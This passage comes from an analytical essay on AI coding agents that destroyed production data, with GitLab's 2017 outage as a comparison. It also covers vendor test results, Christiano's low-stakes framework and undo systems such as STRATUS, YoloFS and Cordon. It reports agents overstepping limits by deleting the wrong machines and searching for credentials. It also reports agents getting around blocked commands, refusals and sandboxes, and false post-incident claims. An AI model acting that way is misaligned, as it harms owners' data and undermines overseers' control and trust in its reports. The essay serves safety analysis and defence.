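Railway made almost this comparison by accident when, days after the PocketOS loss, it gave customers 48 hours to cancel the same API request, a change that did not require retraining a model. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident, switching the tests to a temporary database was enough to protect the live records.

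A fault in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol provides another example. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that developers had seen the model delete files and even whole production databases. Willison (2026) quotes the explanation of Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team. The model tried to redefine HOME, a variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, so that it pointed to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux said this happened "most commonly" when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands. (Techzine turns this into "almost always".)

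A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have blocked the deletion. The model may have made the same mistake just as often inside sandboxes, where it did no harm and nobody had a reason to report it. The reports therefore can't show that a sandbox makes the mistake less frequent, though they do suggest that it reduces the damage.

### GitLab's deletion in 2017

People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted about 300 GB of the company's live database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives an unusually full account.

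GitLab.com had a primary database and a secondary, a synchronised copy meant to take over if the primary failed. That evening a surge in load left the secondary too far behind to catch up, so engineers had to empty its data folder and copy everything from the primary again. The copying program hung without a useful error message. At about 23:30 UTC one engineer suspected leftover files were the cause and decided to empty the folder again, but he ran the deletion on the primary instead of the secondary. He stopped it a second or two after noticing, but most of the damage was done.

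GitLab had several kinds of copy to fall back on:

- The secondary was empty, because engineers had wiped it in order to repair it.
- A daily export to Amazon's storage service had been failing unnoticed. GitLab was running version 9.2 of the export program on a version 9.6 database, so the program stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
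- GitLab had never switched on daily disk snapshots for its database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough.
- Snapshots made for the test environment did work. The last scheduled one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer had happened to make another by hand about six hours before the deletion, to prepare a load test.

GitLab restored the six-hour-old snapshot. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. The company estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code in users' repositories survived because GitLab stored it separately.

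If nobody had prepared a load test that day, GitLab would have lost almost a day of data to the same mistake by the engineer, or about 20,000 projects at the same rate. GitLab began making hourly snapshots afterwards, which would have limited the loss from the same mistake to an hour of data, or about 800 projects.

The comparison can't show whether agents make such mistakes more or less often than people. It does show that a command run on the wrong machine, combined with an untested backup, can cause a loss like PocketOS's without AI or ill intent.

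GitLab chose to improve recovery and to make it clearer which machine an engineer was using, rather than forbidding particular commands. It reasoned that a safer version of the deletion command would not protect against a corrupted disk or the many other ways of losing data. Its ideal was an environment where "you can make mistakes but easily and quickly recover from them".

### Broken instructions and borrowed credentials

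When an agent breaks an instruction, the responsibility seems to fall on the model, but the instruction affects only how likely the damage is, not how severe it is. Replit's agent broke a code freeze, and PocketOS's agent broke a rule against guessing. Obeying the freeze would have prevented the deletion of SaaStr's records, but once Replit's agent had broken it, the freeze had no effect on how many records were deleted or whether Neon still had their history.

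Instructions can make malicious actions much less likely. OpenAI's safety-test report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes simulated hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on the model. In these exercises, someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. The model took malicious actions against outside targets, such as planting harmful code in open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet use more explicitly.

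These were attacks on other people's software, so the figures don't apply to deletions. Still, a clear ban cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, not to zero, so a company that runs an agent thousands of times has to plan for the remaining cases.

The PocketOS case is harder because the agent, which Crane had put to work in staging, found on its own a token that worked on production. Using the token took the agent beyond staging, but an agent's environment includes everything it can reach, whether or not the owner remembers it is there. The possible loss was already large once someone had saved the token in a readable file, and any program or intruder that found the file could have caused it.

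How likely an agent is to search for credentials depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a job that could not read its files in cloud storage. GPT-5.6 Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied access tokens to another machine, although the user had only asked it to keep the job running. The later GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less overall in OpenAI's simulations, but it searched for credentials more often than Sol. It is safest to assume that an agent will find any token on the machine where it works.

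The PocketOS token also shows why the environment sets only an upper limit on the damage. The token covered the whole account, but the agent used it to delete one volume. A different model might have reported the mismatched credential and stopped, or might have deleted several volumes.

### Protections that the agent can remove

The strongest objection is that an agent may change the stakes itself, by deleting the backups or widening its own permissions. Anyone with the right permission can turn off AWS's deletion protection with a single command. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen by someone who had blocked `rm -rf`, the Unix deletion command. According to the post, Codex found the command blocked and deleted the files with a Python script it wrote.

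OpenAI has measured how often its models try to get past a barrier. In one test, a second model had just refused a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In 0.3% of runs, Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured review system. In another test, where the barrier was an ordinary warning or an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI says that most of these situations were low-stakes, and that its usual safeguards, which it had switched off, would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

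In a simulated coding task, the user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A rule allowed only the main version to go live, so Astra edited the deployment script to permit an exception and tried again. The rule existed only in a file that Astra could edit.

The claim about environments holds despite this objection if "environment" means only the limits an agent can't remove. The owner has to ask what the agent could destroy with any series of commands, not just the next one. If the agent has permission to switch off deletion protection, that protection only adds a step. A backup in another account stays safe if the agent can't obtain that account's credentials.

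A limit that looks permanent may still have a flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but it means that a sandbox may contain one model and not a more capable one, so severity may depend on the model too. As far as anyone has reported, no agent in the ten main cases broke through a working technical barrier, so the claim that severity depends on the environment fits those cases well. The claim is less certain for models that are good at finding security flaws.

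### Why "I panicked" is weak evidence

Replit's agent wrote afterwards, in reply to an upset user, that it had "panicked". A model trained on human writing will tend to produce the kind of apology a person would give, so the statement is weak evidence that the agent acted rashly out of fear, though many headlines treated it as a confession.

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. Suppose the agent either misread an empty query result or knowingly ignored the freeze to finish its task, and the two seem equally likely. If it would write "I panicked" 60% of the time in either case, the two remain equally likely after we read those words. Nobody has shown that the agent would write them more often in one case than in the other.

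The same messages contained false statements about whether Replit could restore the database. An agent that was wrong about something so easy to check deserves little trust about its own motives, which are much harder to check. Its claims about the commands it ran are more useful, because investigators can compare them with a log.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an apology afterwards. OpenAI monitors this reasoning for misbehaviour and found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made destructive behaviour easier to detect. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning, and OpenAI says it would soon lose much of its confidence in such monitoring if the trend continued.

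A model may also knowingly break a rule to finish the user's task, which is neither an accident nor a hostile plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of the user's goals. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it is aware of transgressing when it does. Sottiaux's phrase for the deleted home folders, "honest mistake", fits a mix-up between two folders but would not fit a knowing violation.

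No one has shown a hostile motive in any of the cases, but most victims had only a conversation and perhaps a command log, which would not reveal such a motive. Developers can see more, and Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards during internal use, it was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. OpenAI has a severity level for behaviour that belongs to a broader misaligned plan, and has not seen Astra reach that level.

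These findings make a hidden goal unlikely but don't rule it out. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at carrying out side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

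The pattern of damage is some further evidence that these deletions were mistakes. An agent that wanted to destroy a company's data would go after the backups, but PocketOS's and Grigorev's backups disappeared as a side effect of deleting something else, and neither agent is known to have looked for other copies. Protections designed for mistakes may fail against an agent that means to do harm, so it would be unwise to assume that every future deletion will be a mistake.

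### Tests of destructive behaviour

Developers have begun to test how often their models destroy data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a dangerous command. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during the task. The model may treat undoing these changes as cleanup, but doing so deletes user work that may exist nowhere else.

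OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to the Codex program telling the model to ask the user about conflicts. In OpenAI's test of whether models preserved such edits, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, up from 0.76 for the previous model, according to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI. If the score is the share of runs without a destructive action, the failure rate fell by half, from 24% to 12%.

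The next generation lost some of this improvement. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI explains that it gave earlier models extra cautionary instructions, but trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that it could work more independently. Some of the earlier models' caution may therefore have come from their instructions.

A model can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing, so OpenAI also measures how often the model finishes the task correctly without overwriting the user's work. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, so even the best models failed at least one requirement more than half the time on these deliberately difficult tasks.

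For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a different test, set in realistic office software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of runs and Astra in 0.0%, though any rate below one in 2,000 would round to 0.0%. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask for approval, Sol's rate was also 0.0%. In practice, the policy also depends on the person answering the requests to judge them well.

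Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) has a section on destructive and reckless actions. A third-party summary, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, explains that "reckless" covers acts that ignore either an explicit safety constraint or common sense. It reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions in production.

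Anthropic also tested models on real sessions, according to *Claude Code*, a page of the same summary. Researchers took internal sessions in which a model had deleted files, stopped other people's jobs or forced changes through in Git. They cut each session off just before the destructive act and had models continue from there. In sessions where Opus 4.6 had originally acted destructively, it did so again about 40% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so about 15% of the time.

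Opus 4.6 repeated its earlier action only 40% of the time, even though the model and the situation were the same. Chance evidently plays a large part in whether a session ends in a deletion, so an agent that has handled a task safely once may not do so the next time.

| Test | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a user's edits, February 2026 (OwnYourAI's copy) | Score; higher is better | GPT-5-Codex 0.66; GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75; GPT-5.2-Codex 0.76; GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 |
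| Preserving a user's edits, July 2026 (OpenAI) | Score; higher is better | GPT-5.5 0.88; GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, Terra 0.81, Luna 0.73 |
| Office tasks without the approval policy, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Runs with a destructive action | GPT-5.6 Sol 2.9%, Terra 2.4%, Luna 2.4%; GPT-6 Astra 0.0% |
| Destructive actions in production, April 2026 (*Reckless Agentic Behavior*) | Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5 25.0%; Claude Opus 4.6 8.2%; Claude Mythos Preview 0.8% |
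| Opus 4.6 sessions resumed before a destructive act, April 2026 (*Claude Code*) | Runs with a destructive action | Claude Opus 4.6 about 40%; Claude Mythos Preview about 15% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies' models. They also use difficult or hand-picked situations, so they don't measure how often ordinary users lose data.

OpenAI simulated everyday work by taking 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and having Astra and Sol each produce the next stage, while another model simulated the responses of outside systems. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). These flags also cover uploading private data and disabling monitoring, so the rate for deletions alone must be lower.

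One of Sol's flagged actions closely resembles the public cases. A user authorised it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. According to OpenAI, Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It shut down running programs and force-deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. In internal use, it worked around safety checks or started other agents with permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million.

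A 2026 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan tests agents against hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, including destroying data. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so the gap may be misleading. No attacker is known to have been involved in the ten main cases, and resistance to these attacks would not have prevented them.

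On most of these measures, newer models do less damage, though GPT-5.6 was an exception. But when failures become rarer, each one can do more damage, because people give a reliable agent more access and watch it less. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* lists this among the reasons Mythos Preview was both Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The failure rate fell about thirtyfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview. If a company then let the agent work on systems worth a hundred times as much, without improving its backups, its expected loss would roughly triple.

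### Who blames what

Prisma, whose database tool emptied the 22 tables in July 2026, blames such losses on tools like its own. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) calls these losses "tool failures" and gives the example of an agent that dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field.

The project's settings file pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for that. When a database tool of this kind detects that a change would destroy data, it prints a warning and stops, but the warning also names the option that overrides it, such as `--accept-data-loss`. A person might stop at the words "data loss", but an agent trying to get the command to succeed may treat the message as one more error with a known fix.

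Madden concludes that stronger warnings won't help and that the tool should not offer the catastrophic command at all. Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database. Before it changes a database's structure, it checks that the database is in exactly the state the change was planned for, so a change meant for a test database should fail on a production database in a different state. An agent can still use the `-y` option to approve a destructive change, but only the deletions on a specific list, whereas the old option let it approve whatever the command turned out to destroy.

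This would probably have saved most of the 87 tables. Madden is promoting a product, but he admits its main limit is that no tool can stop an agent with the database credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Most of Prisma's changes make a deletion less likely. Only a planned service, which would make a backup before each change and keep the credentials away from the agent, would also make a deletion less severe.

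Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, Amazon blamed "user error" for the Kiro outage, and Grigorev blames himself. He told Rootly that he would not have unpacked the old state file and then run `terraform destroy` by hand, because he knows what that does. But he also says the real problem was that the process he designed let Claude reach production at all.

These people are partly answering different questions. Whoever trained the model, wrote the warning or skipped the approval prompt affected how likely a deletion was, while whoever set the permissions and arranged the backups affected how severe it was. Crane has a good case against Railway on severity, because Railway's API deleted data immediately and its dashboard did not. His case is weaker where he could have limited the loss himself by keeping a recent copy elsewhere. An agent's developer is still open to criticism when a backup is missing,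 because even a reversible deletion takes the owner time to reverse.

GitLab handled blame differently. It publicly called the engineer "team-member-1", and GitLab (2017) reported that community members had written to ask how he was. Its post-mortem covered both the command run on the wrong server and the failed recovery, which it attributed to nobody being responsible for testing the backups. The 15 follow-up tasks included hourly snapshots, automated restore tests and a named owner for data durability, but none restricted which commands an engineer could run.

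## Whether restorable data makes an agent's decisions low-stakes

Limits on what one command can destroy also affect how safely a developer can let a model learn from its mistakes. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a low-stakes setting as one where people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions, so only its average behaviour over a long time matters. A backup that an agent can't reach brings a company closer to that setting, but it protects only against data loss and doesn't correct the model.

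### Christiano's definition

Christiano imagines an AI that makes T decisions in a row. For a coding agent, a decision could be one command or one whole task. Two quantities describe the setting:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can cost. To measure it, Christiano compares the best and worst things the AI could do at that moment, and assumes that it behaves as people want from then on.
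- k is the delay before correction, counted in decisions. By the time the AI makes decision t + k, its developer has been able to retrain it on everything that happened up to decision t.

The goal is a total result within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system, one that does what people want at every step, would achieve. The O means "at most some fixed multiple of", so the formula shows how the gap can grow with T, the number of decisions, but not its exact size. If T rises from 10,000 to 40,000, √T rises from 100 to 200, so the limit on the total gap doubles while the limit on the average gap per decision halves.

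The product ρk is the total damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. Christiano's goal is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same condition. Both ρ and k depend on what the agent can reach and how quickly the developer retrains it, and neither measures how well the model behaves.

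### Why a good training objective would be enough

Developers normally worry that a model will behave well in training and badly in situations that training didn't cover. In a low-stakes setting, they don't have to anticipate those situations and can wait until one arises, let the model make mistakes, score the results and retrain. The model may perform poorly for a while whenever its work changes, but the damage stays small. The main remaining problem is designing a training objective that scores decisions correctly.

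Christiano's argument rests on adding up the costs of separate decisions. Suppose an aligned system would earn $100 over three decisions. The real system's first decision costs $3, its second costs nothing and its third costs $2, so it ends with $95. The $5 gap equals the sum of the three costs because the cost of each decision includes its later consequences. Training that makes individual decisions less costly therefore shrinks the total gap.

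Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form when the training problem is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck short of the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers only an informal argument that neural networks would do about as well. He also grants that nobody can compute exactly how bad a decision is, so developers would have to train on estimates, and he assumes that the AI can't quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

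### One company, two kinds of backup

The following company and its figures are invented. It runs online booking for dental clinics, and once a day it gives a coding agent a maintenance task on the live database. Each task counts as one decision. The company makes a backup every night at 02:00.

Suppose first that the agent can't reach the backups. The worst it can do to the data is delete the database at 01:59, when the latest backup is almost 24 hours old. Rebuilding a day of bookings from emails and phone calls costs $8,000, and refunds for the four-hour outage cost $500 an hour. So ρ is $10,000.

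If the agent can delete the backups too, it can destroy every record, which would force the company to close. The company is worth $2 million, so ρ is $2 million.

The model's developer needs 30 days to collect failure reports and release a corrected version, so k is 30 decisions. If the agent can't delete the backups, ρk is $300,000, or 15% of the company's value. This assumes that the agent does its worst every day and nobody stops it. If the agent can delete the backups, ρk is $60 million, but the company has only $2 million to lose, and one bad decision can take all of it before the corrected version is released.

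Now suppose 1,000 such companies use the same model. The developer still needs 30 days, but k is now 30,000, because k counts decisions, not days. If the agent wrongly deletes a database in one task out of 10,000, three companies lose a database before the correction arrives.

| | Backups the agent can't reach | Backups the agent can delete |
|---|---|---|
| Worst loss from one decision (ρ) | $10,000 | $2 million |
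| One company, 30 decisions, every one as bad as possible | $300,000 | $2 million, which is everything |
| 1,000 companies, 30,000 decisions, every one as bad as possible | $300 million | $2 billion, which is everything |
| 1,000 companies, three wrong deletions | At most $30,000 | At most $6 million |

Whether the setting is low-stakes depends on whose losses one counts. The $6 million in the last row is 0.3% of the 1,000 companies' combined value, and a developer who looks at that total might well call the stakes low, but the owners of the three companies that closed would disagree.

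The figure of three deletions also depends on the agent's errors being independent of each other, which may be optimistic for copies of one model. If a new version of a database program changes what a common command does, the agent could make the same mistake at all 1,000 companies on one day. That would cost at most $10 million if the companies had backups the agent couldn't reach, but without such backups they would lose everything.

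If a company's agent can delete the backups, the company's ρ is $2 million from the start, even while all the backups still exist. Deleting only the backups causes almost no loss by Christiano's measure, since an agent that behaved well afterwards would make new ones. But once the backups are gone, the next decision could cost $2 million, and ρ has to hold for every decision, including that one.

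### When a mistake is final

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that guarantees like the one Christiano relies on usually assume the learner can recover from every mistake. They study a learner that can make irreparable mistakes, and they multiply its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up its rewards. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a high average, but only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

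The learner in their model can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that in general it must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if ordinary methods can learn the mentor's way of acting, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also do useful work. These agents mostly follow an ordinary learning method and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

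The assumption about similar situations holds less well for coding agents. A test database and a live one can have the same tables and nearly the same name, yet a deletion that is harmless in the test database can be ruinous in the live one. The agent would have to notice the one detail that differs and ask before deleting, but PocketOS's agent, by its own account, guessed instead.

### Restoring the data does not correct the model

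A backup lowers ρ but leaves k unchanged. Restoring the database undoes the deletion but does not change the model, so the agent may delete the same database again if the same task comes up.

A rollback can make an agent more likely to repeat a destructive action. Restoring a Replit checkpoint rolled back the agent's memory along with the code and data, so the agent could lose its record of what had gone wrong. In Anthropic's test of resumed sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its destructive behaviour about 40% of the time.

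Some researchers therefore restore the environment but keep a note of the failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, then adds a memory of the failed attempt. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent must give a concrete reason when it calls its rollback tool, and it then continues from the earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. Such a note may prevent a repeat in the same session, but it does not retrain the model, so an agent at another company using the same model does not receive the lesson.

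Developers can also respond faster than by retraining, perhaps within hours, if they withdraw the model, add a warning to its instructions or block a command in the program that runs it. In the invented example, a fix after one day instead of 30 would cut the decisions made before correction from 30,000 to 1,000. But someone has to report the mistake first, and a user who restores the data in two minutes may not bother, so easy recovery could delay the fix.

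Repeating a task after a restore can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, hits an error and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its records now show the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. Services often ignore exact repeats of a request, but the empirical study *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may reword the request slightly, so the server treats it as new. The study cites a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such double payments.

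### Harm outside the database

Backups cannot undo some consequences of an agent's actions. If an agent exposes a list of patients, restoring the database does not remove the copies that other people have made. Someone who receives a mistaken email may act on it before the sender notices. And by the time AWS customers got their cost-reporting tool back, they had already gone hours without it.

These harms matter for ρ because ρ is a maximum over everything the agent could do. Suppose the booking company's agent can also send email, and sending the patient list to the wrong address would cost $500,000 in fines and lost customers. Moving the backups out of the agent's reach would then lower ρ from $2 million to $500,000 instead of $10,000. Better backups would not lower it further, but removing the agent's email access would.

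Leaks are also fairly common in the public reports. In the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined, leaked secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations, deletions 39%, and overwriting and other writes 44%.

Even a perfect copy of the data may not be safe to restore. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both failed the second condition because only their providers could restore the newest data.

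Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens when someone else edits a file after the agent changes it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A program that merged the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a similar test, they undid an agent's creation of a database table by deleting the table. The database then looked exactly as it had at the start, but a row that someone had since added was gone.

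### Undo systems for agents

Researchers have been trying to build undo into agents since at least April 2024, when Patil, Zhang and colleagues, in *GoEX*, proposed letting people check an agent's actions after it takes them instead of before. They argued that a result is often easier to judge than code. Because checking afterwards is risky, their program, also called GoEX, provides an undo function where possible and tightly limits the agent's permissions where it isn't. They give the example of a sent email, which can't be undone, so a cautious user might let the agent read email but not send it.

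GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can keep the change in an open transaction, which the database guarantees to reverse if the user rejects it, though this slows other work. Or it can ask the model to write a second command that reverses the first, and test both on a small mock database. The GoEX paper acknowledges that a reversal written by the model comes with no guarantee. Without a saved copy of the data, it may be useless for a deletion, because reversing the deletion of a table only creates an empty table.

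Several later systems plan the reversal in advance. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a task, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that repair cloud services. The system records each change on a stack and undoes the most recent one first. It refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For instance, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

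After each attempt of up to 20 commands, STRATUS checks whether the service is in a worse state than before, and reverses the attempt if so. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, it fixed 9 of 13 simulated failures. It fixed only 3 when it could retry but not undo failed attempts, and 2 when it had a single try. These figures are rough because there were only 13 problems, but they suggest that undo makes an agent more useful as well as safer, because failed repairs no longer pile up.

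STRATUS measures a service's state by alerts, broken service commitments and lost machines. It might keep a change that deleted old records nobody was using, since the deletion would not trigger an alert. Its safety guarantee also depends on undo restoring the earlier state exactly, which its developers say is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that uses a simpler signal, whether a command returns an error. The system blocks commands on a list of destructive ones and takes a snapshot before any other command that changes something. It restores the snapshot if the command fails and discards it otherwise. This protects against a half-finished installation but not against most of the deletions in the public cases, because those commands succeeded. Unless `terraform destroy`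 was on the list of blocked commands, the system would have discarded its snapshot after the command deleted Grigorev's platform.

Other systems keep an agent's changes provisional until someone accepts them. YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, stores every file change separately and leaves the original files untouched. After each command, the agent sees a list of what changed and can go back to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user accepts or rejects the remaining changes, and the agent can't accept them itself.

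In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the job. One script, for example, copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected these changes, but only if the user read the list of them more critically than Claude did. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 projects.

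YoloFS would probably have saved the stock-options project, because the 48,218 deletions would have waited for the developer's approval. It would not have held back the request that deleted PocketOS's volume, because that request changed nothing on the local disk.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to cover outgoing actions as well. It applies local file changes to a shadow copy and holds messages and other outside requests in an outbox. It checks the task as a whole before releasing anything, which can catch problems that no single step reveals, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password, summarising it and posting the summary to a chat channel.

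In a test of 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and an agent without a defence completed all 45. Cordon could also undo local changes in a median of about four milliseconds. But its developers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for, so the perfect score may not carry over to other mistakes. The prototype also leaves the `.git` folder out of its snapshots to save time, so it may not protect a project's version history. Cordon also can't take back a message it has released, though it can record the release.

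Little research on agents deals with undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those 27 only correct an agent's memory, and the survey found even fewer that undo effects on the outside world.

### Lowering the stakes and knowing that they are low

One could conclude from these cases that engineering determines whether an agent's decisions are low-stakes. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway introduced a 48-hour delay that made the same kind of destructive request reversible, and YoloFS and Cordon do something similar for other kinds of action. Buhl and colleagues also treat low stakes as something a developer can engineer, but must then argue has been achieved in each deployment.

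Buhl and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI that does research for the company that made it. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report. The company then resets the datacentre and continues to train the model while it is in use. The resets limit how far the AI can build up a harmful plan, and the training keeps k small. Even so, they claim only that the AI's decisions are plausibly low-stakes, assuming the datacentre is secure.

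An ordinary company's coding agent works under much looser conditions. It usually has a network connection, its changes persist from one day to the next, and the company can't retrain the model. Backups compensate for this only where data is concerned.

The cases also support the more pessimistic conclusion that users can't tell in advance which setting they are in. Crane and Grigorev misjudged ρ in both directions, first by trusting their backups and then by not knowing that their providers had copies.

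Published descriptions of tools don't reliably show whether their effects can be undone, either. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 such tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. They could compare their class with the one implied by the maker's labels for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118. In 20 cases, an agent following the labels could have acted without the approval required under the researchers' class.

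Those classes are drafts, so a maker who disagrees with one isn't necessarily wrong. When Sufi, who helped design the classes, reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, his rating matched the draft for only 75, and he usually rated the others as harder to undo. If he agrees with the draft only about half the time, a user connecting a new tool in a hurry has little chance of judging it correctly.

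The optimistic conclusion is right about what is possible, but the pessimistic one should carry more weight when someone decides how much freedom to give an agent, because assuming that the stakes are low doesn't protect the owner. An owner can check part of this assumption by making a trial copy of the system, deleting it with the agent's own credentials and trying to restore it. Restoring a system can't undo a leak, so for disclosure the owner has to rely on limiting what the agent can read and send.

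### How low-stakes settings can still go badly

Christiano imagined a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change would take thousands of small steps. He did not claim that such a world would be safe, since an AI could still do great harm there if people did not understand what it was doing. The situation could get worse gradually without any single step looking alarming.

A database can deteriorate in the same way. Suppose the booking company's agent merges duplicate patient records, and each day it wrongly merges the records of five pairs of patients with similar names. The company keeps backups for 30 days. After 60 days the live database contains 300 wrong merges, and even the oldest backup contains 150. Restoring that backup would also discard a month of bookings.

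Each of those merges was easy to reverse on the day it happened. Retraining would not help either if the people scoring the agent's work approved a merge because two names looked similar, since the model would then learn to make more such merges.
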